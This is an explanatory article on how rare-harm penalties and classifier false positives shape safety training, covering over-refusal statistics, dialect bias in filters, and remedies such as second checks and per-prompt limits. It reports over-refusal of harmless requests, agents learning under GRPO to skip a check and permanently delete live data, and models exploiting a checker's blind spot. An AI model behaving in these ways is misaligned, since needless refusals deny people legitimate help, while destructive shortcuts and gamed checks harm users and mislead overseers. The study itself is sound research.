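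### Which harms are costly enough?

Few people would give up 105 useful answers to prevent one rude joke, but 105 seems far too low a limit for preventing usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others, which implies a K of at least 999 or 999,999. Other tasks are fine even if most of the users mean harm, which implies a K below 1.

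Anthropic gives the example of a user asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks Claude should probably answer. K therefore depends on more than severity, because preventing an answer achieves little if the user can find the same instructions elsewhere.

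K also depends on what the innocent users lose. If the model replaces each suppressed answer with one that is 90% as useful, the break-even value in the example falls from 105 to about 10.5 whole answers. The loss can also be unusually large. A reply that confirms someone's delusion may do grave harm, but the innocent replies a classifier mistakes for it probably go to other people in distress, who need a good answer more than most users do.

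Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected the filter to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests.

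That was a judgement about trade-offs, so it was not base rate neglect. But such a judgement is easier to defend for a filter than for a training penalty. Users could see when the filter had blocked them, and a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic could also correct the filter by retraining a small classifier. A penalty changes the chat model itself, and users may never notice which answers it no longer gives.

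### Who loses the innocent answers?

The break-even rule adds up losses but doesn't account for who bears them. Suppose the million answers go to 10,000 users, 100 each. If the false flags are spread evenly, each user loses about one answer and can still use the model. If they all fall on 100 toxicologists and nurses, those users lose nearly every answer and can no longer use the model. The second outcome is worse, even though the total number of lost answers is the same.

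Classifiers' mistakes are often concentrated in particular kinds of text. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers tended to classify tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

A filter can block more innocent requests from one group without any gain in safety. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested a prompt filter for image generators that was trained only on Standard American English. Its average accuracy was 95%, but only 68% for the group it served worst. False-positive rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by 11.5 percentage points on average, while true-positive rates differed by at most 0.07 points. The filter blocked more harmless requests from dialect speakers but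 caught harmful ones at nearly the same rate. Results varied widely between training runs, and a balanced training set removed the gap.

Some measured gaps between groups come from the wording of the test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a GLM model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers controlled for wording, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. The cause matters for deciding how to fix the classifier, but the people affected lose the same answers whether it reacts to the name of their group or to phrases they use more often.

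### When average reward favours the risk

So far the concern has been penalties that are too heavy. Dong and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which training makes a model careless about a real but rare harm. Their models are agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Every request is innocent, but carrying out some of them could cause harm. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete four programs from a test system. Occasionally the label for the test system points to the live one, and deleting the programs permanently destroys the company's data. The agent can check where the label points by making one extra call, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

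Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 such tasks in which the hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. They also adapted two existing benchmarks, CAPE-Bench and the retail part of τ-bench, and set the hazard rate to 10%.

In the paper's worked example, acting directly loses 1.5 points in one episode out of ten, an average of 0.15. Checking loses 0.3 every time, so acting directly has the higher average reward. But a risk-averse user might prefer checking. With the degree of risk aversion in the paper, a 10% chance of losing 1.5 points is as bad as a certain loss of 0.53, which is worse than the 0.3 lost by checking. The average loss from acting directly would also be 0.53 if the penalty for the harm were 5.3 points instead of 1.5, so in a simple choice like this one, risk aversion has the same effect as a larger K.

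Their method, TAP (Tail-Aware Post-training), puts this preference into the advantages. It standardises the rewards in a group as GRPO does, then weights each episode by exp(−2 × standardised reward), so the worst episodes dominate the update. This table applies both methods to a made-up group of 16 episodes:

| What the agent did | Episodes | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
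| Acted directly and succeeded | 13 | 0.9 | +0.32 | +1.00 |
| Checked first | 2 | 0.7 | −0.19 | +0.99 |
| Acted directly and caused harm | 1 | −0.7 | −3.8 | −14.9 |

Under GRPO, the 13 successes slightly outweigh the disaster. The average advantage of acting directly is +0.03, so the agent learns to skip the check. Under TAP, acting directly averages −0.14 and checking gets +0.99.

Dong and colleagues trained three models. The table shows the share of hazardous SafeTask episodes in which each model caused harm, with the share of hazard-free tasks it completed in brackets:

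| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% (96.7%) | 84.8% (88.2%) | 78.9% (95.9%) |
| GRPO | 99.7% (99.7%) | 99.3% (98.9%) | 99.0% (99.5%) |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6% (99.5%) | 98.0% (98.3%) | 99.3% (99.1%) |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3% (99.4%) | 94.8% (96.8%) | 95.9% (96.0%) |
| TAP | 66.5% (99.0%) | 81.6% (94.1%) | 56.9% (94.8%) |

GRPO made every model more dangerous, while TAP made each one safer than before training. TAP still left a lot of harm on SafeTask, especially for OLMo. It did better on CAPE-Bench, where GRPO raised harm from 31–51% to 86–99% and TAP lowered it to 0%, 28% and 25%. On τ-bench, where only Qwen was trained, harm was 51% before training, 55% after GRPO and 3% after TAP. Completion there was low throughout, at 16%, 14% and 20% respectively.

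The models did not become safer by refusing. An agent that does nothing also gets a low reward, so TAP penalises that too.

GRPO failed partly because of how the tests were designed. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask task only if acting directly had the higher average reward, by 0.03 to 0.30, and most of the requests told the agent to use as few tool calls as possible. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO learns to risk a rare disaster when doing so raises average reward, but not how often this happens in ordinary tasks. Most results also come from a single training run.

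Average reward doesn't fully explain why the eightfold penalty failed. With SafeTask's median hazard rate of 8% and median harm cost of 0.70, multiplying the penalty by eight adds about 0.39 to the average cost of acting directly. That is more than the largest lead acting directly could have over checking, so average reward should now favour checking on a typical task. Dong and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which limits the size of a violation's advantage however large the penalty is. They did not test the larger penalties without that division.

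### Sampling the danger more often

TAP can only learn from a hazard that occurs in training. If no episode in a group of 16 causes harm and only one checks first, that episode has the lowest reward, and TAP gives it the −14.9. This was uncommon in the experiments, which used groups of 32. At a hazard rate of 10%, only about 3% of such groups contain no hazard. At a rate of one in ten thousand, 99.7% would contain none, and TAP could teach the agent not to check.

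Developers can solve this by sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur. On CAPE-Bench and τ-bench, Dong and colleagues put the hazard in 40% of training episodes. To keep the objective at the true rate of 10%, they used importance weighting, which multiplies each case's influence by:

weight = true probability ÷ sampling probability

Hazardous episodes got a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 and safe ones 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Suppose acting directly earns 1 in a safe episode and −1 in a hazardous one, while checking always earns 0.7:

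| Calculation | Acting directly | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| True average, hazard in 10% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sample average, hazard in 40%, no weights | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Sample average, hazard in 40%, with weights | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Without the weights, training would prepare the agent for a world where four in ten requests hide a disaster. Relative to safe episodes, hazardous ones would also count six times as much as their true frequency justifies. If a developer raises a one-in-ten-thousand harm to half of the sample, that factor is 9,999. Oversampling without weights therefore sets a value for K in effect, often without anyone having chosen it.

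The new base rate matters most when the model can't distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones, as with these hidden hazards. If a prompt is openly dangerous, the optimum formula gives the same best answer however often the prompt appears in training. But the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training mostly on dangerous ones can still make it more cautious about harmless ones that resemble them.

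Weights have a cost when they become extreme. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, describes the effective sample size, which measures how much information a weighted sample contains:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as one weight comes to dominate. For 100 episodes with the weights from CAPE-Bench, it is about 73, which is a modest loss in return for four times as many hazards. If dangerous prompts are one in ten thousand in live use but 99% of a training sample of 1,000, the ten ordinary prompts get weights of about 100 each and the other 990 get weights near zero. The effective sample size is then about 10, so the updates would vary greatly depending on which ten ordinary prompts were drawn.

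Importance sampling works well for measurement when used moderately. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for most queries, importance sampling with 1,000 samples per query gave about the same estimates of harm as ordinary sampling with 10,000.

### Caution does not require an inflated score

K already accounts for how bad a poisoning would be, which is separate from how likely an answer is to cause one. Wanting to err on the side of caution about poisonings is therefore not a good reason for a developer to leave classifier scores uncorrected.

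Suppose preventing one harmful answer is worth losing K = 1,000 innocent ones, and a classifier calibrated on balanced data gives an answer a score of 0.9. At a prevalence of one in ten thousand, the true probability that the answer is harmful is about 0.09%, so the expected harm is equivalent to losing 0.9 innocent answers. That is slightly less than the one answer the developer would lose by penalising it, so the developer should not penalise it. The uncorrected score puts the expected harm at 900 innocent answers, which is what the true probability would give if K were a million. For an answer scored 0.2, the effective K is about eight million, because uncorrected scores overstate the probability by a larger factor when they are low.

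A medical study shows how to separate the two choices. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted which of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours had cancer. About 20% did. They trained some models on the original data and others on data artificially balanced between women with and without cancer.

Balancing the training data didn't help the models distinguish patients with cancer from those without, and it made the predicted risks far too high. The log odds were too high by 1.3 to 1.5, close to the 1.44 that the prevalence correction predicts. With a cut-off of 0.5, a model trained on the original data caught only about 30% of the cancers. With a cut-off of 0.19, it roughly matched the models trained on balanced data, which caught about 70%, and its probabilities remained accurate. Elkan likewise recommends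 estimating the probabilities from the original data first, then taking into account how bad each kind of error is.

TAP avoids this problem because a rule checks the state of the simulated system for harm, so an episode never loses reward for harm it did not cause. If a classifier were used instead, the only flagged answer in a group of 16 could get an advantage of −14.9 whether it was prohibited or innocent. The example classifier would flag about 105 innocent answers for every prohibited one, so risk-averse training would push the model hardest away from innocent answers that were wrongly flagged.

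## Which changes to training reduce the damage?

The most direct remedy is to check flagged answers a second time before reducing their reward. In the one-million-answer example, a good second check could raise precision from 0.94% to about 46%. A developer can also leave a rare harm out of the reward and filter for it after deployment, where a mistake affects only one answer. Other remedies correct the reward, change the training prompts or replace the fixed penalty weight. Researchers have tested most of them on maths problems or on prompts chosen for being harmful, so estimates of how well they work for a rare harm rely partly on calculation.

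### Measure the classifier on the model's own answers

A developer can start by estimating the classifier's error rates on the answers that training will score. The developer draws a random sample of those answers, and people label every flagged answer in it and a smaller sample of the rest. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training.

Lee and colleagues' runs produced 256 answers per step, so 40 steps give 10,240 answers. The example classifier, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag about 102 of them. If the mistakes were independent, this sample would be large enough to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study of maths checkers in which errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, 10,240 answers provide about as much information as 2,200 independent ones, so the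 developer needs nearly five times as many for the same precision.

The rates also change during training. One automatic checker of maths solutions rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If the example classifier's true-positive rate fell in the same proportion, its correct flags would drop from 95 to 24, while its false flags would stay at 9,999. The training reward may not show such a decline. In a run that used the model's own majority answer as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

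With new measurements, the developer can recalibrate the scores. Suppose that 20% of answers are prohibited at the start of a run and 0.04% near the end, as in the earlier example of a model that learns to refuse. An answer with a calibrated score of 0.5 at the start should score about 0.0016 near the end. A developer who calibrated only at the start would penalise such answers about 300 times too heavily near the end.

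Recalibration cannot fix a classifier that confuses murder mysteries with murder plans, because it gives every answer with the same score the same correction. Sorting the false flags by subject will reveal the confusion, and the developer can then retrain the classifier on those examples. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a maths judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. Across ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and none collapsed. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough.

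Group normalisation can also undo the recalibration, so a developer who recalibrates under GRPO should consider leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

### Check flagged answers twice

A slower and stricter check is practical if it runs only on the answers that the first classifier flagged. In the one-million-answer example, that is 10,094 answers, or about 1% of the total. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. It confirms about 85.5 of the 95 prohibited answers and 100 of the 9,999 allowed ones, so precision rises to 46%.

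The penalty now suppresses about 1.2 innocent answers for each prohibited one, compared with 105 before. With GRPO, about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers contains a false flag, down from one in 13. However, 14.5 prohibited answers now escape the penalty instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the second check is as good at recognising innocent answers after the first check has flagged them as it is in general. That is often false. The first classifier has selected the innocent answers that look most dangerous, and whatever misled it, such as a list of household poisons, may mislead the second check too. The table keeps the second check's success on prohibited answers at 90% and varies how many false flags it confirms:

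| False flags that the second check confirms | Innocent answers penalised | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |

A developer therefore has to measure the second check's false-positive rate on innocent answers that the first check flagged. That rate could be 50% even if the rate on an ordinary test set is 1%. Using a different company's model for the second check may not help much, since leading models make similar mistakes as judges. One attempt to combine judges' votes while accounting for these shared mistakes closed at most 11% of the gap between their real performance and that of independent judges.

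In maths training, second checks have brought modest gains. TinyV uses a small language model to reread only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, as a second check in safety training would reread only flagged answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Another method that combined rules with a model gained 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. TinyV's developers did not report how often it approved wrong answers. The equivalent mistake in safety training is clearing a prohibited answer, and a model could learn to write answers that the second check wrongly clears.

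A developer with a very accurate but expensive check could instead use it on every answer in some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this in arithmetic experiments where the ordinary checker had a blind spot that the model could exploit. When they used a perfect checker at every tenth step, models that had stopped improving were able to learn, though later than usual. Preventing a complete collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary checker.

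Anthropic uses a two-stage filter for its Claude models. The company says the first stage reads the model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. According to the United Nations University, the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the whole system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so more than 99% of first-stage flags do not lead to a refusal.

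This is good evidence that a second stage can remove most false alarms in real use, but most of the remaining refusals could still be mistaken. If one exchange in ten thousand were harmful and the filter caught every harmful one, four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

### Correct the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows a classifier's error rates, a formula can make the penalty right on average. Suppose a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. The corrected value is:

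corrected flag = (flag − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the example classifier, a flagged answer gets 0.99 ÷ 0.94 = 1.053 and an unflagged one gets −0.011. Innocent answers then average exactly 0 and prohibited ones exactly 1.

This correction hardly changes what the model learns, so it does little to fix base rate neglect. It subtracts the same constant from every answer, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. It also makes the difference in reward between flagged and unflagged answers about 6% larger, which the developer could have done by raising the penalty weight by 6%. An innocent answer that the classifier wrongly flags still loses reward.

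The formula can increase the damage when error rates differ by subject. Suppose the classifier flags half of the innocent answers about household poisons and 95% of the prohibited ones. A correction for that subject would divide by 0.45, the difference between those rates, which would more than double the penalty. If the false flags fall on answers that name chemicals, the model would learn even faster to avoid naming them.

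Correcting training updates for a reward model's error rates can restore a signal that random errors have weakened. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimate these rates from labelled examples. Their method improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on programming.

Cai and colleagues proposed two corrections for a checker's errors in 2025. One needs both of the checker's error rates, while the other needs only the rate at which it rejects correct answers, the equivalent of a safety classifier's false-positive rate. The software can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that, when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the model scored 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With the errors of real checkers, the two corrections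 raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both are applied after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

The correction failed on errors that depended on the question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen maths model on problems where half the answer keys had been replaced with the model's own mistakes. They gave the second of Cai and colleagues' corrections the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate, but it still did only about as well as plain GRPO on the same data. All five methods they tried finished 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points behind plain GRPO with correct keys.

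If an answer key lists 12 when the correct answer is 15, the checker rejects every 15 and rewards every 12. Knowing that half of all keys are wrong does not reveal which ones are. The model learned these mistakes easily because it already tended to make them. A model trained only on wrong keys earned 149% more reward on average than one trained on correct keys.

Zhu and Kang found a similar loss from human errors in training data. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. With Cai and colleagues' correction, the gap was still 5.1 to 16.3 points. A classifier that flags nearly every mention of bleach makes the same kind of mistake, so correcting for a single overall error rate is unlikely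 to protect harmless answers about cleaning.

### Train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Another remedy changes the training prompts. Xue and colleagues, whose experiments showed refusal spreading to harmless requests with similar wording, also tested a way to prevent this. They had GPT-4o list the harmless parts of each harmful training prompt and write a harmless request that kept them. For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents legally. To check that nothing harmful remained, they required GPT-4o to answer the new request.

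This produced 248 harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues compared them with about 22,000 general prompts from a public dataset, Alpaca. In both cases they used reinforcement learning to teach a Llama 3 model, from which someone had removed the safety training, to refuse harmful requests:

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, Koala | 5.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
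| Harmless prompts refused, JailbreakBench | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts answered, JailbreakBench | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Harmful prompts answered, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

The matched prompts made the model refuse less and also made its refusals more selective. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, the gap between the two refusal rates grew from 33 percentage points to 77. With supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 96% of school maths problems when trained with general prompts and 1% when trained with matched prompts.

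But the model also answered more harmful requests, including a quarter of those in SORRY-Bench, and it still refused over half of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. This trade-off depends partly on how closely the training prompts resemble the harmful originals. When Xue and colleagues kept fewer details of the originals in supervised fine-tuning, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% or 60%, depending on the version, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests answered fell from 8% to about 4%. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a vague or useless reply would have counted as an answer.

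If a classifier wrongly flags answers about bleach, adding harmless questions about bleach to training gives it more chances to do so, and the penalty may suppress the subject faster. To avoid this, the developer can leave the harm score out of the reward for these prompts, which are already known to be harmless, and reward only helpfulness. The classifier's false flags would be a good source of such prompts because they come from the subjects that the penalty is most likely to damage. This does not protect subjects that the developer has not thought of or sampled.

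### Reward answers that the classifier finds easy

Boundary Guidance is a reward for models whose answers pass through a filter before users see them. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, point out that a plain penalty can leave answers just below the filter's threshold, where its verdicts are least reliable. Their reward favours answers that the filter can judge with confidence, whether it allows or blocks them:

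- If the score is below 0.5, reward = helpfulness − score.
- If the score is 0.5 or higher, reward = helpfulness + score.

An answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.78 at a score of 0.02, 0.31 at 0.49 and 1.78 at 0.98. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to an obviously prohibited answer, on the assumption that the filter will block it. Ball and Haupt derive the reward by calculating what users and society gain, but they drop a constant of 1 only for the upper half of the score range. Restoring it would reduce the reward of 1.78 to 0.78. A second version, which leaves out helpfulness, keeps the constant and so treats scores of 0.02 and 0.98 equally.

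They trained four models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts, of which 3,000 were ordinary requests and the rest were harmful questions or attempts to get past a model's defences. GPT-4.1 rated the answers that came through the filter, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harm:

| Model | Helpfulness: before, with full reward, with classifier only | Harm: before, with full reward, with classifier only |
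|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 2.26, 1.40 | 0.27, 0.17, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 2.75, 2.75 | 0.19, 0.04, 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 2.66, 2.67 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 2.71, 2.80 | 0.14, 0.03, 0.05 |

Harm fell in every model, and the full reward changed helpfulness only slightly. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest model refused almost everything, but the larger three did not. Ordinary prompts, the KL term and a short training run may all have kept the larger models from over-refusing, so these results do not justify rewarding safety alone.

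Ball and Haupt measured the gains against untrained models and did not train a model on the plain penalty, so the gains may come from penalising harmful answers at all and have little to do with the boundary. They also tried rewarding answers to unsafe prompts for being more obviously unsafe, so that the filter could catch them more easily. This raised harm in three of the four models and lowered helpfulness in all four. For the largest model, the number of blocked answers rose from 33 to 305.

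Boundary Guidance does little to protect innocent answers when the harm is rare. Below a score of 0.5, where most innocent answers should fall, it works as a probability penalty with a weight of 1. An innocent answer that scores 0.3 because it mentions bleach still loses 0.3 in reward. If the classifier scores an innocent answer above 0.5, training pushes the model to make it look more dangerous, and the filter then blocks it.

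### Set a limit instead of a penalty weight

A developer who has no good way to choose a penalty weight can set a limit on harm and let the software choose. After each step, the software raises the weight if measured harm is above the limit and lowers it if harm is below:

new weight = old weight + step size × (measured harm − limit), but never less than 0

Safe RLHF is a method from 2023. Ball and Haupt describe it as training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximising helpfulness within a limit on harm. This improves on a fixed penalty weight because the penalty can shrink when the model is already safe enough.

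That advantage disappears if most flags are false positives. Suppose a developer allows one prohibited answer in a thousand and measures harm by counting flags. In the one-million-answer example, the true rate is a tenth of the limit, but the classifier flags about ten times as many answers as the limit allows. The penalty weight therefore keeps rising until the model stops producing most of the innocent answers that the classifier flags. Under GRPO, increasing the penalty also soon has little further effect on violations.

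Limiting refusals of harmless prompts is more reliable. A refusal is easier to recognise than a rare harm, and a few thousand harmless prompts are enough to measure a refusal rate of 1%. The developer also doesn't need to estimate how common the harm is. Such a limit guards against over-refusal but not collateral suppression.

A limit on the average refusal rate can still allow severe harm to a few users. A model that refuses every harmless question about overdoses can meet a 1% limit if those questions make up one prompt in a hundred. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies limits to each prompt separately. It sets a minimum probability of refusal for every unsafe training prompt and a maximum for every safe one. Each prompt has its own weight, which rises while the model breaks that prompt's limit. Subject to these limits, training keeps the model close to a helpful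 reference model.

They tested this with supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1,000 ordinary examples and about 12,000 safety examples. The table compares a fixed penalty weight, two settings of an average limit and separate limits. The last column measures how far the model moved from the helpful reference on ordinary prompts:

| Method | Harmless replies to unsafe prompts | KL divergence from the reference |
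|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | 71% | 1.9 |
| Average limit, looser | 53% | 0.37 |
| Average limit, stricter | 78% | 5 |
| Separate limit for each prompt | 96% | 0.2 |

Separate limits gave the safest model and changed its ordinary behaviour least. In another test, the model refused all the unsafe prompts and lost 5% of its win rate on ordinary instructions, while the alternatives lost 9% at the same refusal rate. Making the average limit stricter or the fixed penalty heavier did not remove the largest violations. In a related experiment on ranking search results, both methods mainly improved cases that were already easy.

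These results depend on correct labels for which prompts are safe. If a prompt is mislabeled, its separate limit would push the model hardest on exactly the wrong example. Hounie and colleagues partly address this by letting training loosen a prompt's limit in exchange for a penalty, which gives up some safety. With the looser of two such settings, 60% of replies to unsafe prompts were harmless.

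The same problem makes separate limits risky for classifier scores. If the developer required every answer to score below some value, the penalty on a wrongly flagged answer would keep growing until the model stopped giving it. Separate limits therefore work better for refusals of prompts that people have confirmed to be harmless than for a noisy measure of rare harm.

### Leave the rare harm to a filter

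The developer can also remove the penalty for the rare harm from the reward and have a classifier check live traffic instead. The example classifier would still block 9,999 harmless answers in every million, but each mistake affects only one answer, and the model does not learn from it.

Some filters now make far fewer mistakes than that. UNU puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's current two-stage system at 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. In automated tests, the first version cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, and Anthropic found no statistically significant rise in refusals on live traffic. That result is less reassuring when the harm is rare, because a false-positive rate of 0.38% is 38 times the prevalence in the one-in-ten-thousand example.

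Filters for more capable models have blocked more. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges and each was equally likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

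Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the cybersecurity filter blocks so that Anthropic can be more confident of catching the harmful ones. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier that it expected to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

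For the August update to its biology filter, Anthropic spent several weeks correcting such mistakes. It rewrote the rules that define what the filter's classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It also consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. If Anthropic had instead trained the model itself to avoid biology, it would have had to find out which harmless subjects the model avoided and train it to discuss them again.

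A filter leaves the harmful ability in the model, so it protects only while the developer controls how people use the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter. A developer who releases weights therefore has more reason to accept the drawbacks of a training penalty. The filter must also run on every exchange, although Anthropic estimates that its two-stage system adds only about 1% more computation.

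Filters can also concentrate the loss on a few professions. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which made it unsuitable for professional biology research. But developers can vary a filter between users, which they can't do with a training penalty. Anthropic has introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards.
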